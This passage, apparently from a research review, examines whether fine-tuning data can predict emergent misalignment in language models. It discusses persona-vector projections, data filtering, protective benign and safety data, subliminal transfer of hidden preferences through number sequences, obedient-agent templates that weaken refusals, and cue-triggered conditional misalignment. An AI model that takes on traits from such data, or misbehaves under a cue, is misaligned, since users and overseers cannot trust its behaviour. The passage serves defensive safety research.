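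Projection difference therefore keeps the sign of the effect but ignores how similar the training and test prompts are, so it gives the same forecast for every test prompt. Distances between prompts capture that similarity but not the sign. A single forecast can't match both results in Kaczér and colleagues' experiment, where benign data cut misalignment by 23 points on general questions and by 1.5 points on legal ones.

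### Forecasting a mixture by averaging

In an invented example, the average projections onto an "evil" vector are:

| | Training answers | Model's own answers | Projection difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset A | 4.0 | 1.0 | +3.0 |
| Dataset B | −0.5 | 0.5 | −1.0 |

If B supplies a quarter of the mixture, the mixture's projection difference is $0.75\times3.0+0.25\times(-1.0)=2.0$. Suppose that in earlier runs the evil score, on a scale from 0 to 100, was about $12+10\,\Delta P$. The forecast score is then 42 after training on A alone and 32 after training on the mixture. With neutral filler in place of B, the projection difference would be 2.25 and the score 34.5. Dilution would therefore account for 7.5 of the 10 points of counteraction, and B's content for the other 2.5.

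The averaging is exact, but the forecast also assumes that the datasets' effects add. The line fitted to single datasets has to hold for mixtures, and B has to shift the model as much when trained with A as it does alone.

Kaczér and colleagues' results contradict this assumption in at least one case. The model's own answers have an average projection difference of zero by definition, so adding 5% of such data should lower the mixture's average by about a twentieth and reduce misalignment from 25% to perhaps 24%. Misalignment actually fell to 2.54%. A 5% addition could bring the average to zero only if its projection difference were negative and 20 times as large in magnitude as that of the harmful data.

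This is probably because the comparison answers become out of date. As A changes the model, the model's own answers to B's prompts also move along $v$. If their average projection in the example rises from 0.5 to 3.0, B's projection difference goes from −1.0 to −3.5, and B counteracts A much more strongly than the first measurement suggested. Measuring again after briefly training on A might capture this, though the prediction would then require some training.

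The forecast also depends on the scale on which effects add. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) analyses training that maximises a reward with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. If the reward combines several independent concepts, each adds a term to the log probability of an answer, and so multiplies the answer's relative probability. In the earlier invented case, B cuts the odds of a harmful answer sixfold, which lowers the starting model's rate by less than one percentage point. Adding effects in percentage points therefore forecasts a rate of about 19% for the mixture, while adding them in log odds forecasts 4%. The paper's result describes the ideal outcome of reward training, not finetuning on a mixture, but it suggests that log odds are the better scale. Changing the scale doesn't help with the model's own answers, since their projection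 difference is still zero.

### Whether opposing examples cancel

In 2026, researchers tested a similar average on a wider set of traits, using OLMo 3 (an open model with 7 billion parameters) and several Llama and Gemma models. They measured how each model ranked 265 values, using 43,960 questions that force a choice between two values. They built a vector for each value from example answers, projected the average of the finetuning data onto each vector, and used the projections to forecast which values would rise or fall most relative to the others. To compute the average, they used the difference between each training answer and the model's own answer for ordinary finetuning, and the difference between the preferred and rejected answers in each pair for preference training.

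The forecasts correlated positively with the actual changes in most models. Embeddings from a text encoder did better than activations for ordinary finetuning but failed on a dataset of buggy code, whose text looks like normal programming. Activations gave a moderate correlation there, which suggests that they contain information that the text lacks about the effects of narrow data.

The method may have detected mostly whether a dataset makes the model more or less cautious. Many of the 265 values rise and fall with a model's general tendency to refuse requests, and using only the few main directions among the value vectors sometimes predicted the changes slightly better than using the full vectors. Predicting changes in caution is still useful for safety data, but it is weak evidence that a developer could forecast all 265 values independently.

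One experiment split datasets in half to test whether opposing examples cancel. OLMo became safer after training on only the safer half of WildChat, a collection of real conversations, than after training on all of it. Similarly, preference training on the less safe half of a helpfulness dataset made the model less safe than training on the full dataset did. In both cases, removing the half that opposed the full dataset's overall effect strengthened that effect. Dilution can't easily explain this, because the remaining examples were unchanged and nothing replaced the removed ones. Training on only the opposing half produced smaller, less predictable changes.

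Equal projections in opposite directions had unequal effects. Swapping the preferred and rejected answers in a preference dataset reverses the sign of every difference but leaves its size unchanged. The swapped version, which taught caution, changed the model more strongly and more predictably than the original. If effects were proportional to projection, the changes in values would have been equal and opposite. It seems easier to reinforce OLMo's existing caution than to undo it. If this holds more widely, averaging will underestimate the effect of protective data.

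Another preference dataset showed why the model's own answers matter to the forecast. Training on it made the model less safe, because even the preferred answers were less safe than those the model already gave. The forecast had been that the model would become safer, since the preferred answers were safer than the rejected ones.

These forecasts rank values against each other but don't give the absolute size of any change, so they couldn't predict that Llama models trained on bad medical or financial advice would become overtly misaligned.

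Work by Bhalla and colleagues suggests that the size of a dataset's average projection can be misleading when only a few examples show a trait. They rewrote the answers to 5% of the prompts in two training sets to display a trait such as overconfidence or formality. After finetuning on the first set and preference training on the second, Llama-3.1-8B clearly showed the trait, for all five traits they tried. Averaging over the whole dataset would shrink the rewritten answers' projection to a twentieth of its size, which could easily look negligible.

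### Filtering mixed datasets

In most tests of behaviour directions, researchers finetune a model on one dataset at a time. The most direct evidence about mixtures comes from filtering experiments, in which researchers combine harmful and harmless examples, use a direction to choose which ones to remove, and finetune again.

Kowal and colleagues used four datasets, covering extreme opinions, medical advice, code and school maths, each half benign and half harmful. They ranked the examples in each dataset by estimated contribution to an "evil" score. They compared three ranking methods: projection difference, influence functions (which estimate from gradients how removing an example would change the model) and their own method, which applies influence functions to a persona vector. Removing the top-ranked examples consistently lowered the retrained model's score, and their method worked best.

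Training on only the top 10 to 20% of examples could produce a more evil model than training on the full mixture. For insecure code, training on the full mixture gave an evil score of about 1 out of 100, while training on a selected subset gave a score roughly ten times as high. The full mixture contains that subset, so the remaining examples must have counteracted it rather than displaced it within a fixed budget. The subset run also had fewer training steps, which could account for some of the difference.

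Projection difference did better than ordinary influence functions on opinions and medical advice, where the harmful data resemble the test questions. It was less reliable than gradient methods on maths mistakes, which are unlike any question about evil. This fits the derivation, because $M$ matters most when training and test prompts differ. Projection difference was faster, though, taking 142 seconds to score 1,000 examples, while influence functions took about 1,160 seconds, excluding the time to calculate curvature.

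Minegishi and colleagues filtered by closeness to many directions instead of one. They used sparse autoencoders to find the 100 features most associated with toxic text and the 100 most associated with insecure code. In five models, the average cosine similarity between the two groups was 0.14 to 0.30, compared with 0.04 to 0.08 for secure code. Within the Gemma-2 family, models with higher similarity also gave more misaligned answers, but this pattern didn't hold across families. Llama-3.1-8B had the highest similarity, 0.30, and gave 35 misaligned answers, while gpt-oss-20b had a similarity of 0.17 and gave 81.

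They then pooled secure and insecure code, removed the half closest to the toxic features, and finetuned on the rest. The numbers of misaligned answers were:

| Training data | Gemma-2 2B | Gemma-2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code only | 97 | 63 |
| Secure code only | 56 | 16 |
| Both | 87 | 62 |
| Both, random half removed | 84 | 53 |
| Both, half nearest toxic features removed | 57 | 27 |
| Both, filtered by a judge model | 59 | Not reported |

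The drop from 87 to 57 is the 34.5% reduction reported in the paper's abstract. The paper is inconsistent about how the geometric filter compares with the judge. The abstract calls the filter's result "comparable or slightly lower", while the introduction describes the filter as more effective. With counts this small, 57 and 59 are indistinguishable. Both are also close to the 56 misaligned answers after training on secure code alone, so there may have been little left for either filter to remove.

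The judge's prompt was also poorly suited to the task. The judge had to decide whether the code served violence, hate, sexual content or crime, and to ignore code that was merely buggy. A judge prompted to look for security flaws might have done better. The geometric filter is still clearly better than random removal, and the larger relative reduction in the 9-billion-parameter model supports this.

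The unfiltered rows provide a direct test of averaging. If the pool contained equal amounts of each kind of code, the random half is about as large as either dataset alone, and averaging would predict 76.5 misaligned answers for the smaller model and 39.5 for the larger. The actual counts were 84 and 53, so the secure code counteracted less than its share of the data suggests. Kaczér and colleagues' benign data counteracted far more than its share suggests. Averaging can predict too much or too little misalignment, so a single correction factor wouldn't fix it.

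### Adding a dataset's representation to the model

A persona vector requires the developer to name a trait in advance. In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) instead try to simulate the effect of the data on any behaviour that a test can measure. Their task, which they call Data2Behavior, is to take a starting model and a training set that looks harmless and estimate how often the model will show an unintended behaviour after finetuning.

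Their method, Manipulating Data Features, runs the starting model on the training examples and averages the hidden state at the last token of each. This gives a mean vector $\bar h_D^{(\ell)}$ for every layer $\ell$. While the model answers the test questions, they add a multiple of this mean to its hidden states:

$$\tilde h^{(\ell)}=h^{(\ell)}+\alpha\,\bar h_D^{(\ell)}.$$

The forecast is the rate of the behaviour in these altered answers. Unlike projection difference, the method doesn't subtract the model's own answers, so $\bar h_D$ also reflects the data's subject and format.

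Their main test used four datasets that each shift a model's preferences, although people and language models had removed any example with a visible connection to the preferred item. The table gives the percentage of Qwen3-14B's answers that name the item when asked for a favourite:

| Item | Before finetuning | Forecast | After finetuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4 | 25.8 | 30.0 |
| United Kingdom | 5.4 | 13.0 | 11.2 |
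| Ronald Reagan | 9.4 | 22.0 | 98.4 |
| New York City | 75.8 | 83.0 | 3.4 |

A keyword search and a GPT-4o judge detected nothing in any of the datasets, and adding a random vector gave rates below 2%. The method correctly predicted the direction of the change for three of the four items and came reasonably close on its size for two. It missed most of the increase for Reagan, and its prediction for New York City was badly wrong.

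Even the successes are hard to judge, because Wang and colleagues tried values of $\alpha$ from 0 to 8 and reported the best result. In a safety test, finetuning on ordinary instructions raised the rate of unsafe answers from 40.75% to 44.85%. Setting $\alpha=1$ gave 46.90%, but they reported 52.10%, the highest rate in the sweep, which came from $\alpha=2$. Choosing the highest rate can never predict a fall, because $\alpha=0$ reproduces the original model. That may be why the method failed on New York City. A fair test would fix $\alpha$ using some datasets and apply it to others.

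Adding a vector also differs from training in which layers it works at. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) found in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* that steering Qwen2.5-14B produced the most unsafe answers at middle layers and very few at early or late ones. Yet finetuning only the last three layers could teach the model to give unsafe medical advice, and finetuning the first three spread unsafe advice to other subjects more readily.

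The method is much faster than finetuning. For pandas, it took 449 seconds on one processor with Qwen3-14B, compared with 2,519 for training. Four examples were enough to predict that the preference for Reagan would rise. But every example in these datasets carried the bias, and Wang and colleagues left mixtures of biased and normal data to future work. One could calculate a mixture's mean vector by averaging, as with projections, but the forecast wouldn't be a simple average, because the model processes the added vector together with each question. It isn't known whether this makes the forecast more accurate.

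### Traits that leave no visible trace in the text

Subliminal learning is a particularly hard case for any method that starts from the data. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the set-up that Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2025. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, then have it continue sequences of random numbers. They discard any output that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers and finetune a "student" model on the rest, without the instruction. In some cases, the student then names cats much more often than before when asked for its favourite animal. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and for a few animals in Qwen2.5-7B.

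A reader or a text encoder would see only numbers in this data, so the model's own hidden states are the most promising place to look for a hidden bias. Wang and colleagues found that, at later positions in the text, the hidden states gave "New York City" a higher probability for data biased towards the city than for normal data. But finetuning Qwen3-14B on the normal data lowered its preference for the city from 75.8% to 0.8%, and finetuning on the biased data lowered it to 3.4%. The difference in hidden states matches the small gap between these two results, but it doesn't predict the large drop that both datasets caused.

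The training method limits how accurate any forecast from the data can be. Nief and colleagues finetuned Qwen2.5-7B on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves. The original model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. After finetuning, the figure was 1.0% at LoRA rank 2, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512. The rank with the strongest effect differed between animals, and the effect disappeared with full finetuning. A forecast that uses only the dataset and the starting model predicts the same figure for ranks 2 and 32, so it must be wrong by at least 24.7 percentage points for one of them.

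In the default set-up, the effect also depended on the name "Qwen" in the model's standard system prompt, a fixed text at the start of each conversation. Switching on the LoRA weights only at the tokens of that name recovered most of the preference for cats and eagles. Projection difference averages only over the tokens of the answer, so it might miss a trait tied to the prompt.

Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile product of LoRA settings. This is convincing for the open models they tested, but OpenAI doesn't publish how it finetunes GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, so the more reliable effect in those models may have another explanation.

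### Which test prompts a dataset reaches

Projection difference leaves out the similarity between training and test prompts, and Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, measure something close to that missing part. They use hidden states from prompts alone, on the view that the training answers set the direction of change and the prompts determine how far it spreads. For each test prompt, they calculate how much of its hidden state lies within the main directions of variation among the training prompts:

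$$\text{overlap}=\frac{\lVert V^\top(h-\mu)\rVert}{\lVert h-\mu\rVert},$$

where $h$ is the test prompt's hidden state, $\mu$ is the mean over training prompts and the columns of $V$ are their main directions, usually 128 of them. An overlap of 1 means that the training prompts vary along every direction needed to describe the test prompt.

Finetuning changed the hidden states of training and test prompts in similar ways, especially where the overlap was high. At layer 32 of 64, using hidden states from the last prompt token, overlap explained about 84% of the variation in how well the changes on training prompts could reconstruct the change on a test prompt, compared with about 3% for random directions. The relationship was much weaker at the last layer (26%) and when hidden states were averaged over all prompt tokens (25% at layer 32). The experiments covered only three combinations of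 model, training data and questions, all with 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models and one harmful dataset at a time.

It is less clear that overlap predicts behaviour. The conference abstract of *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* reports that overlap could explain how aligned the answers to individual questions were after finetuning, whereas the full paper's abstract links overlap only to changes in hidden states. In a separate analysis, Zhang and colleagues predicted alignment scores from the test prompts' original hidden states and explained 22 to 52% of the variation. They fitted this predictor to the finetuned model's scores, so a developer couldn't use it before training.

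Overlap and projection difference could complement each other in a mixture. A developer could calculate each test prompt's overlap with A and with B, and use the results to weight the two projection differences. The forecast for a legal question would then depend mainly on the harmful legal data, and the forecast for an everyday question on the benign data, which is roughly the pattern Kaczér and colleagues found. This combination hasn't been tested yet, and it wouldn't correct for comparison answers that go out of date during training.

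Predicting the absolute size of the effect may still require a trained model. Mukherjee and colleagues finetuned five models on unsafe or sycophantic answers in one subject and measured the same behaviour in other subjects. After they converted each rate to a position on a normal curve and plotted the rates in any two subjects against each other, the points lay close to a straight line, which was roughly the same for different models and training settings. A line fitted to four of the models explained a median of 67% of the variation in the fifth for unsafe answers and 94% for sycophancy. A developer using this method must still train the model and measure its rate in the original subject, but can skip some of the testing in other subjects.

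A line of this kind would probably also fail for mixtures, because Mukherjee and colleagues fitted theirs to models trained on one harmful dataset at a time. Kaczér and colleagues' benign data barely changed the rate on legal questions, so a line fitted without benign data would wrongly predict that the rate on general questions barely changed too.

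## Protection measured when safety or benign data are mixed in

Some benign datasets protect a model against harmful training data much better than others, and a useful forecast would have to tell them apart before training. Several groups have compared protective datasets against the same harmful or risky one, in some cases using the model's activations or losses to choose the protective data. The results give some support for predicting protection from representation geometry, but they conflict on whether protective data should resemble the data it has to counteract.

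### An activation region that predicts protection

The closest match to the question is *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?*, which found that a region in the model's activations predicted which benign datasets protect, while no single property of the data did. The abstract doesn't define the region or state whether it predicts results for datasets that weren't used to find it. These details matter because a hidden state in Qwen2.5-7B has 3,584 entries, and in a space that large some boundary will almost always separate a dozen successful datasets from a dozen unsuccessful ones, even if the split is accidental. Rewriting benign data to fall inside the region worked, which partly guards against this problem because the rewritten data was new. But rewriting also changes the data's length, wording and format, any of which could have helped.

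The content of the added text may explain why the same paper found that longer test prompts shift the measured rate. A short, open question such as "hey I feel bored", one of the standard eight, lets the model choose the topic. *Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment Through the Lens of Data-Mediated Transfer* reports that misalignment appears more readily when prompts leave more room for coherent harmful answers, so extra text that narrows the topic could lower the rate. Extra text could also raise the rate if it resembles the harmful training data.

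*ContextLift* (Mai and Kaczér, 2026) suggests that the content of added text matters more than its length, at least for a single sentence. Mai and Kaczér finetuned Qwen2.5-7B on bad security, legal or medical advice with 20% benign data interleaved, then put one sentence before each standard question. When the sentence described an everyday situation, such as reorganising recipe cards, 1.1% of answers were misaligned after security finetuning, 1.7% after legal and 11.7% after medical. When a matching sentence mentioned the subject of the harmful data, such as changing passwords, the rates were 18.9%, 41.9% and 58.2%. A developer who tests protection with longer prompts therefore has to control what the added text is about.

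### Choosing benign data by a gap in loss

Kaczér and colleagues choose benign examples by comparing models instead of locating the data in a space. For each candidate $d$, a prompt with its answer, they compute the loss under an aligned model, $L_{\text{al}}(d)$, and the average loss under several deliberately misaligned models, $\bar L_{\text{mis}}(d)$. The score is the relative gap:

$$s(d)=\frac{\bar L_{\text{mis}}(d)-L_{\text{al}}(d)}{L_{\text{al}}(d)+\varepsilon}.$$

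An answer scores high if misalignment makes it much less likely. With an aligned loss of 0.5, the score is about 0.6 if the misaligned loss is 0.8, and about −0.1 if it is 0.45. The small constant $\varepsilon$ keeps answers with an unusually low aligned loss, which are often short, from dominating the ranking. To imitate a provider that has never seen the harmful dataset, Kaczér and colleagues used misaligned models trained only on other harmful datasets.

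They took the highest-scoring examples from WildGuardMix, a collection of mostly synthetic instructions and answers. Many of these were refusals, because misaligned models often fail to refuse, and they made the finetuned model's answers less coherent. A second version therefore drops any answer with a word such as "sorry" or "cannot" near its start. With 5% added data, the percentages of misaligned answers to general questions were:

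| Model and harmful data | None added | Random | Selected | Selected, no refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, medical | 19.75 | 4.42 | 3.38 | 1.48 |
| 7B, legal | 25.29 | 2.33 | 2.41 | 0.79 |
| 7B, security | 26.25 | 1.38 | 2.85 | 1.26 |
| 7B, code | 4.01 | 0.58 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| 32B, medical | 35.42 | 11.33 | 16.74 | 7.89 |
| 32B, legal | 40.83 | 3.21 | 13.77 | 4.01 |
| 32B, security | 40.83 | 5.26 | 14.36 | 5.68 |
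| 32B, code | 4.18 | 0.83 | 0.21 | 0.33 |

The filtered selection clearly beat random data on medical advice in both models. On security, random data did nearly as well in the smaller model and slightly better in the larger one. Each figure comes from a single training run, so a difference of a few tenths of a point is too small to interpret.

Results on the larger model are also a reason to doubt that the score predicts protection. On all three kinds of advice, the highest-scoring examples protected less than random ones, by 5 to 11 points. Removing refusals with a simple keyword filter closed most of this gap, so the filter contributed as much as the score did. With 50% added data, the filtered selection was better than random data on all four datasets (0.42% against 1.29% on medical advice, for example), though little misalignment was left to remove at that level.

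In the smaller model, selection most clearly improved coherence. With random data, 26.05% of the security model's answers were incoherent, compared with 14.94% with the filtered selection and 19.38% with no added data. The incoherent answers could have made the misalignment rate with random data look lower, but the two methods were also close among coherent answers alone, at about 1.9% and 1.5%.

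Scoring takes little compute once the misaligned models exist. For a 7-billion-parameter model, Kaczér and colleagues estimate that scoring 10,000 candidates takes 0.7 GPU-hours, while a hundred finetuning runs that could use the result take about 80.

### Why the loss gap is not a distance

The loss gap compares two models on one example and can be positive or negative, unlike a distance, which compares two datasets and is never negative. It doesn't involve dataset A, so it ranks the candidates in the same order whichever harmful dataset a customer uploads.

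The loss gap is much closer to gradient alignment. Let $\Delta$ be the change in weights that turns the aligned model into a misaligned one, and $g_d$ the gradient of the loss on $d$ in the aligned model. If $\Delta$ is small,

$$L_{\text{mis}}(d)-L_{\text{al}}(d)\approx g_d\cdot\Delta.$$

Harmful training moves the weights against the gradients of the harmful data, so $\Delta$ is roughly a negative multiple of their sum. The gap is therefore positive when $d$'s gradient opposes those of the harmful data, which is when training on $d$ should counteract the harmful training. The score measures this opposition over a complete finetuning run, whereas gradient alignment measures it only for the first step.

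This difference matters most for the model's own answers, which protected well although their average starting gradient and projection difference are zero. Suppose the aligned model samples answers $y$ to a prompt $x$ from its own distribution $P_{\text{al}}$. The average gap in log probability is then

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim P_{\text{al}}}\big[\log P_{\text{al}}(y\mid x)-\log P_{\text{mis}}(y\mid x)\big]=D_{\text{KL}}(P_{\text{al}}\Vert P_{\text{mis}}),$$

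which is never negative and grows as the misaligned model departs from the original. The score divides by the length of each answer, so the identity holds only approximately for it, but the score should still predict some protection from this data. The disadvantage is that somebody must already have trained misaligned models, although not on this harmful dataset or on any mixture.

Hidden states can also provide a signed score. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering*, take a set of harmful requests and pair each with a harmful answer and with a refusal. They find the layer that most affects how often the model refuses, and average the hidden states at the final token to get $r_{\text{unsafe}}$ and $r_{\text{safe}}$. An ordinary training example with hidden state $r$ then scores

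$$\cos(r,r_{\text{unsafe}})-\cos(r,r_{\text{safe}}).$$

Before any finetuning, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 3.5% of the requests in HarmBench, a safety test. That rose to 18.5% after finetuning on 1,000 random examples from Alpaca, a set of harmless instructions. It was 39% with the 1,000 highest-scoring examples and 0% with the 1,000 lowest-scoring. In a related model, similarity to the unsafe examples alone was worse at identifying both the most and the least harmful data. This is strong evidence that the starting model's hidden states can be used to predict whether harmless-looking data will weaken safety. But each finetuning run used only one set of 1,000 examples, so the experiment doesn't show which examples would protect against another dataset.

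### Adding a harmful direction during training

Kaczér and colleagues also compared benign data with a defence that acts directly on a behaviour direction. During training, they add a multiple of an "evil" persona vector $v$ to the hidden states at one layer:

$$\tilde h=h+\alpha v.$$

The hidden states then already contain the trait, so training on the harmful answers changes the weights less to produce it. When the developer removes the vector after training, the model has learned much less of the trait. With $\alpha=5$, this method reduced general misalignment in the 7-billion-parameter model by an average of 96.6% over the four harmful datasets, compared with 94.3% for the filtered benign data.

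Steering also interfered with what the training data was meant to teach, which in this case was bad legal advice. Misaligned answers to held-out legal questions fell from 22.73% to 3.93% with steering, but only to 21.73% with the filtered benign data. A provider may not mind that loss, but steering could also suppress a skill that a customer wants. In a separate test, reinforcement learning on school maths normally raised a 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 66% to 91%. Accuracy ended at 38% with the evil vector at $\alpha=5$, and at 91% with 5% benign data interleaved.

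This is probably because steering acts on every training prompt, including A's, while benign data acts mainly on prompts similar to its own. A single direction can therefore suppress a trait on all prompts, but it can't reproduce the pattern of protection that a benign dataset gives.

Penalising the squared distance between the hidden states and those of the original model barely changed general misalignment, which was 26.75% after legal training with the penalty and 25.29% without it. The penalty may have been too weak, since results hardly varied over a hundredfold range of strengths. Penalising changes in the model's output probabilities lowered general misalignment to 2.21%, but also removed more than half of the misalignment on legal questions.

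### Safety data that comes before the task data

Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, found that safety data protected models less well when it resembled the data used in later finetuning. They started from base models with no safety training and finetuned them on 52,000 ordinary conversations plus either 1,000 or 5,000 harmful requests paired with refusals. They then finetuned each model on one of four task datasets: 100 harmless list-writing examples, 100 harmful questions with harmful answers, Alpaca, or SAMSum, a collection of chat conversations with summaries. Their harmfulness score is the percentage of unsafe answers to a separate set of harmful requests.

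They represented each example by the hidden state at the last token of its answer, and scored each safety example by its average cosine similarity to the task data. For each task, they built one safety set from the most similar examples, one from the least similar and one at random. The pool held only 7,774 requests, so the similar and dissimilar sets of 5,000 share at least 2,226 examples, which weakens the comparison between them.

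Their headline result is that dissimilar safety data lowered the harmfulness score by up to 10.33 points more than similar data did. For example, when Llama-2-13B was finetuned on SAMSum after 5,000 safety examples, it scored 80.33% with similar safety data and 70.00% with dissimilar data. Some gaps in their results are larger, up to 20 points in Gemma-2-2B. Across four models, in runs without extra defences, dissimilar data gave the lower score in 31 of 32 comparisons.

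The exception is Llama-2-7B with 5,000 safety examples and the harmful question set, where dissimilar data gave the worst score (69.67%, against 67.00% for similar and 66.67% for random data). If similarity decides the outcome, the random sets should score between the other two, but they gave the worst score in 6 of the 32 comparisons. For example, on Alpaca with 1,000 safety examples, Llama-2-7B scored 56.33% after random data, 48.33% after similar data and 45.33% after dissimilar data.

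A more serious problem is that the models didn't all start out equally safe. The table shows how many points higher the harmfulness score was with similar safety data than with dissimilar data, averaged over tasks and set sizes:

| Model | Before task finetuning | After task finetuning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.3 | 2.6 |
| Llama-2-13B | 5.8 | 6.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 5.5 | 9.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.2 | 4.6 |

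In Llama-2-13B, most of the final gap existed before finetuning on the task data, and in Gemma-2-9B the gap shrank during that finetuning. Only Llama-2-7B started with no gap, and its average final gap of 2.6 points is about eight answers if the test has 300 requests, as the spacing of the scores suggests. So the evidence that protection wears off faster when the safety data is similar to the task data is fairly weak. The evidence that similar safety data was less effective to begin with is stronger, perhaps because examples chosen for their similarity to one task also resemble each other and cover fewer kinds of harmful request.

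### Safety data in the format of the task data

Safety data mixed into a finetuning run seems to help more when it resembles the task data. In *Do as I do (Safely)*, Eiras, Petrov and colleagues (2024) finetuned Llama-2 7B Chat on ordinary tasks such as PIQA, a set of questions about physical common sense. Training on PIQA in its usual format did no harm. They also put the same questions into a template that describes the model as an absolutely obedient agent, or rewrote them as direct instructions. Training on these versions made the model comply with many harmful requests, although a toxicity filter flagged less than 1% of the data.

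As protection, they mixed in harmful requests paired with refusals. One version used this safety data as it was. For the other, a language model first paraphrased it to match the format and style of the task data. When the PIQA data combined three of the harmful formats, the percentages were:

| Safety data | Harmful instructions followed | Harmful questions answered | PIQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
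| None | 7.50 | 54.00 | 74.32 |
| Plain | 27.88 | 54.00 | 77.60 |
| Matched format | 0.00 | 4.00 | 75.96 |

The plain safety data made the model more willing to follow harmful instructions, so its counteraction was −20 points. Eiras and colleagues call this surprising and don't explain it. The model may have learned to refuse requests in the plain format and comply with those in the other formats. Since both kinds of safety data contain the same requests, a forecast based on subject alone would not distinguish the kind that made the model less safe from the kind that protected it almost completely.

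Plain safety data didn't always backfire. In GPT-3.5 with the obedient-agent template, mixing in 10% reduced the harmful compliance rate from 55.96% to 23.85%. Matched safety data reduced it to zero with that template and with the two other harmful formats.

Format also mattered more than quantity. In most of the Llama-2 runs, 1% of matched data kept the rate of following harmful instructions below 5%. With the most harmful format, plain data left the rate at 40% or more at every proportion up to 50%. Models trained with matched data tended to refuse more harmless prompts that sound dangerous than models trained with plain data, though fewer than the original model. Because closeness to the task data can increase both protection and unnecessary refusals, a forecast should cover both.

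These experiments don't show whether it mattered that the safety data was close to the task data or that it was close to the test requests. Eiras and colleagues gave the harmful test requests the same format as the task data, so matching the safety data to the task data brought it closer to both.

### Whether order explains the conflict

The safety data came before the task data in Hsiung and colleagues' experiments and alongside it in Eiras and colleagues'. A toy model shows that order alone could reverse the effect of similarity. Describe each prompt by two numbers: whether the request is harmful, and whether it has the format of the task data. A plain harmful request is $(1,0)$, an ordinary task prompt is $(0,1)$ and a harmful request in the task format is $(1,1)$. The model's tendency to refuse is a weighted sum of the two numbers, with both weights starting at zero. Safety training aims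 for a score of 1 (refuse) and task training for −1 (comply). Gradient descent on the squared error, run to completion, leads to these scores:

| Safety data | Timing | Plain harmful request | Harmful request in task format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Before task data | 1 | 0 |
| Plain | Mixed with task data | 1 | 0 |
| Task format | Before task data | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Task format | Mixed with task data | 2 | 1 |

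When the matched safety data comes first, the model puts half the weight on harmfulness and half on format. Task training then pushes the format weight down to −1, and the refusals that depended on it disappear. In a mixture, the task examples keep the format weight at −1, so the model can refuse the matched safety prompts only by raising the harmfulness weight to 2. Similarity to the task data therefore makes safety data less protective when it comes first and more protective when it is mixed in. The sequential result matches Hiratani's formula for retention, in which a linear network forgets its first task most when the second has similar inputs and different outputs.

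Mai and Kaczér provide the best evidence for the other half. They kept the benign examples, the budget and the random seeds fixed, and changed only a sentence at the start of the prompts in half of the benign data. When they took this sentence from a random prompt in the harmful dataset, the rates on questions that mention the harmful subject fell from 18.9%, 41.9% and 58.2% to 2.6%, 6.1% and 12.8%. Sentences from everyday conversations lowered them to 6.0%, 15.3% and 22.3%, so most of the benefit came from having a sentence of context before the request, and a smaller part came from matching the subject. Every run with the matched sentences did better than every run with ordinary benign data.

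On the standard questions, which mention no such subject, matching made little difference (1.2%, 1.7% and 6.0%, against 1.9%, 2.9% and 5.6%). Similarity to the harmful data helped only where the test prompts also resembled that data, which is further evidence that B's distance from the test prompts matters more than its distance from A. This would also explain a comparison that otherwise contradicts the toy model. Kaczér and colleagues note that their general benign data reduced misalignment on general questions more than correct answers in the harmful data's own subject did in Wang and colleagues' experiments. However, the two experiments used different models and set-ups, so the comparison is weak evidence by itself.

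Evidence on protective data that is trained on first is more limited. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, trained copies of a partly pretrained 1-billion-parameter model on different text for the last 500 million tokens of pretraining, then gave them the same finetuning and preference training. The copies refused harmful requests about equally often after finetuning. Preference training then lowered refusals by 32.2 points in the copy that had last trained on ordinary web text, but by only 24.0 points in the copy that had last trained on safety text. The safety text protected the model only when it came last in pretraining. Order can therefore matter even when the content is the same, but the experiment didn't vary how similar the safety text was to the later training data.

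Benign data added afterwards differs because its effect doesn't have to survive any later training. It can repair a model with very few examples. However, *An Emergent Mirage* found that both misalignment and recovery were highly sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the data, and recommends controlling for response length. A repair may therefore be easy for reasons that have little to do with the distance between the two datasets.

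Order is a plausible but so far untested explanation for the conflict. Hsiung and colleagues' measure of similarity mixes subject with format, while Eiras and colleagues changed only format and style, and the two groups used different tests. A developer who controls the final run can reduce harmfulness far more by adding safety data to that run than by changing how similar the earlier safety data is to the task data. In Llama-2-7B with 5,000 earlier safety examples, adding safety examples equal to 3% of SAMSum lowered the harmfulness score from 39.00% to 4.33% after similar safety training, and from 35.67% to 2.00% after dissimilar training. To test whether order reverses the effect of similarity, researchers would need to train models on matched and unmatched safety data, both before and alongside the same task data, and test each model on harmful requests in both formats.

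## Counteraction that holds in one context and fails in another

Most measurements of protection use general questions. A model can answer these harmlessly and still misbehave when a prompt resembles the harmful training data. Dubiński and colleagues call this conditional misalignment, and they found it after three common remedies: mixing in benign data, finetuning on benign data afterwards, and rewording the training prompts so that the bad behaviour seems acceptable. Their results bear on the assumption that a measurement made before training predicts later behaviour in every context.

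### Mixing in benign data

Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful chat in many proportions and finetuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on each mixture. They asked the standard eight questions with and without a cue, a system prompt telling the model to fill in a template and format its answer as a Python string. The instruction is harmless, but it resembles the coding data. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers, averaged over three training runs:

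| Insecure code in mixture | GPT-4o, no cue | GPT-4o, cue | GPT-4.1, no cue | GPT-4.1, cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | below 0.4 | 22.3 | below 2.1 | 31.2 |
| 90% | below 0.4 | 25.0 | below 2.1 | 43.3 |

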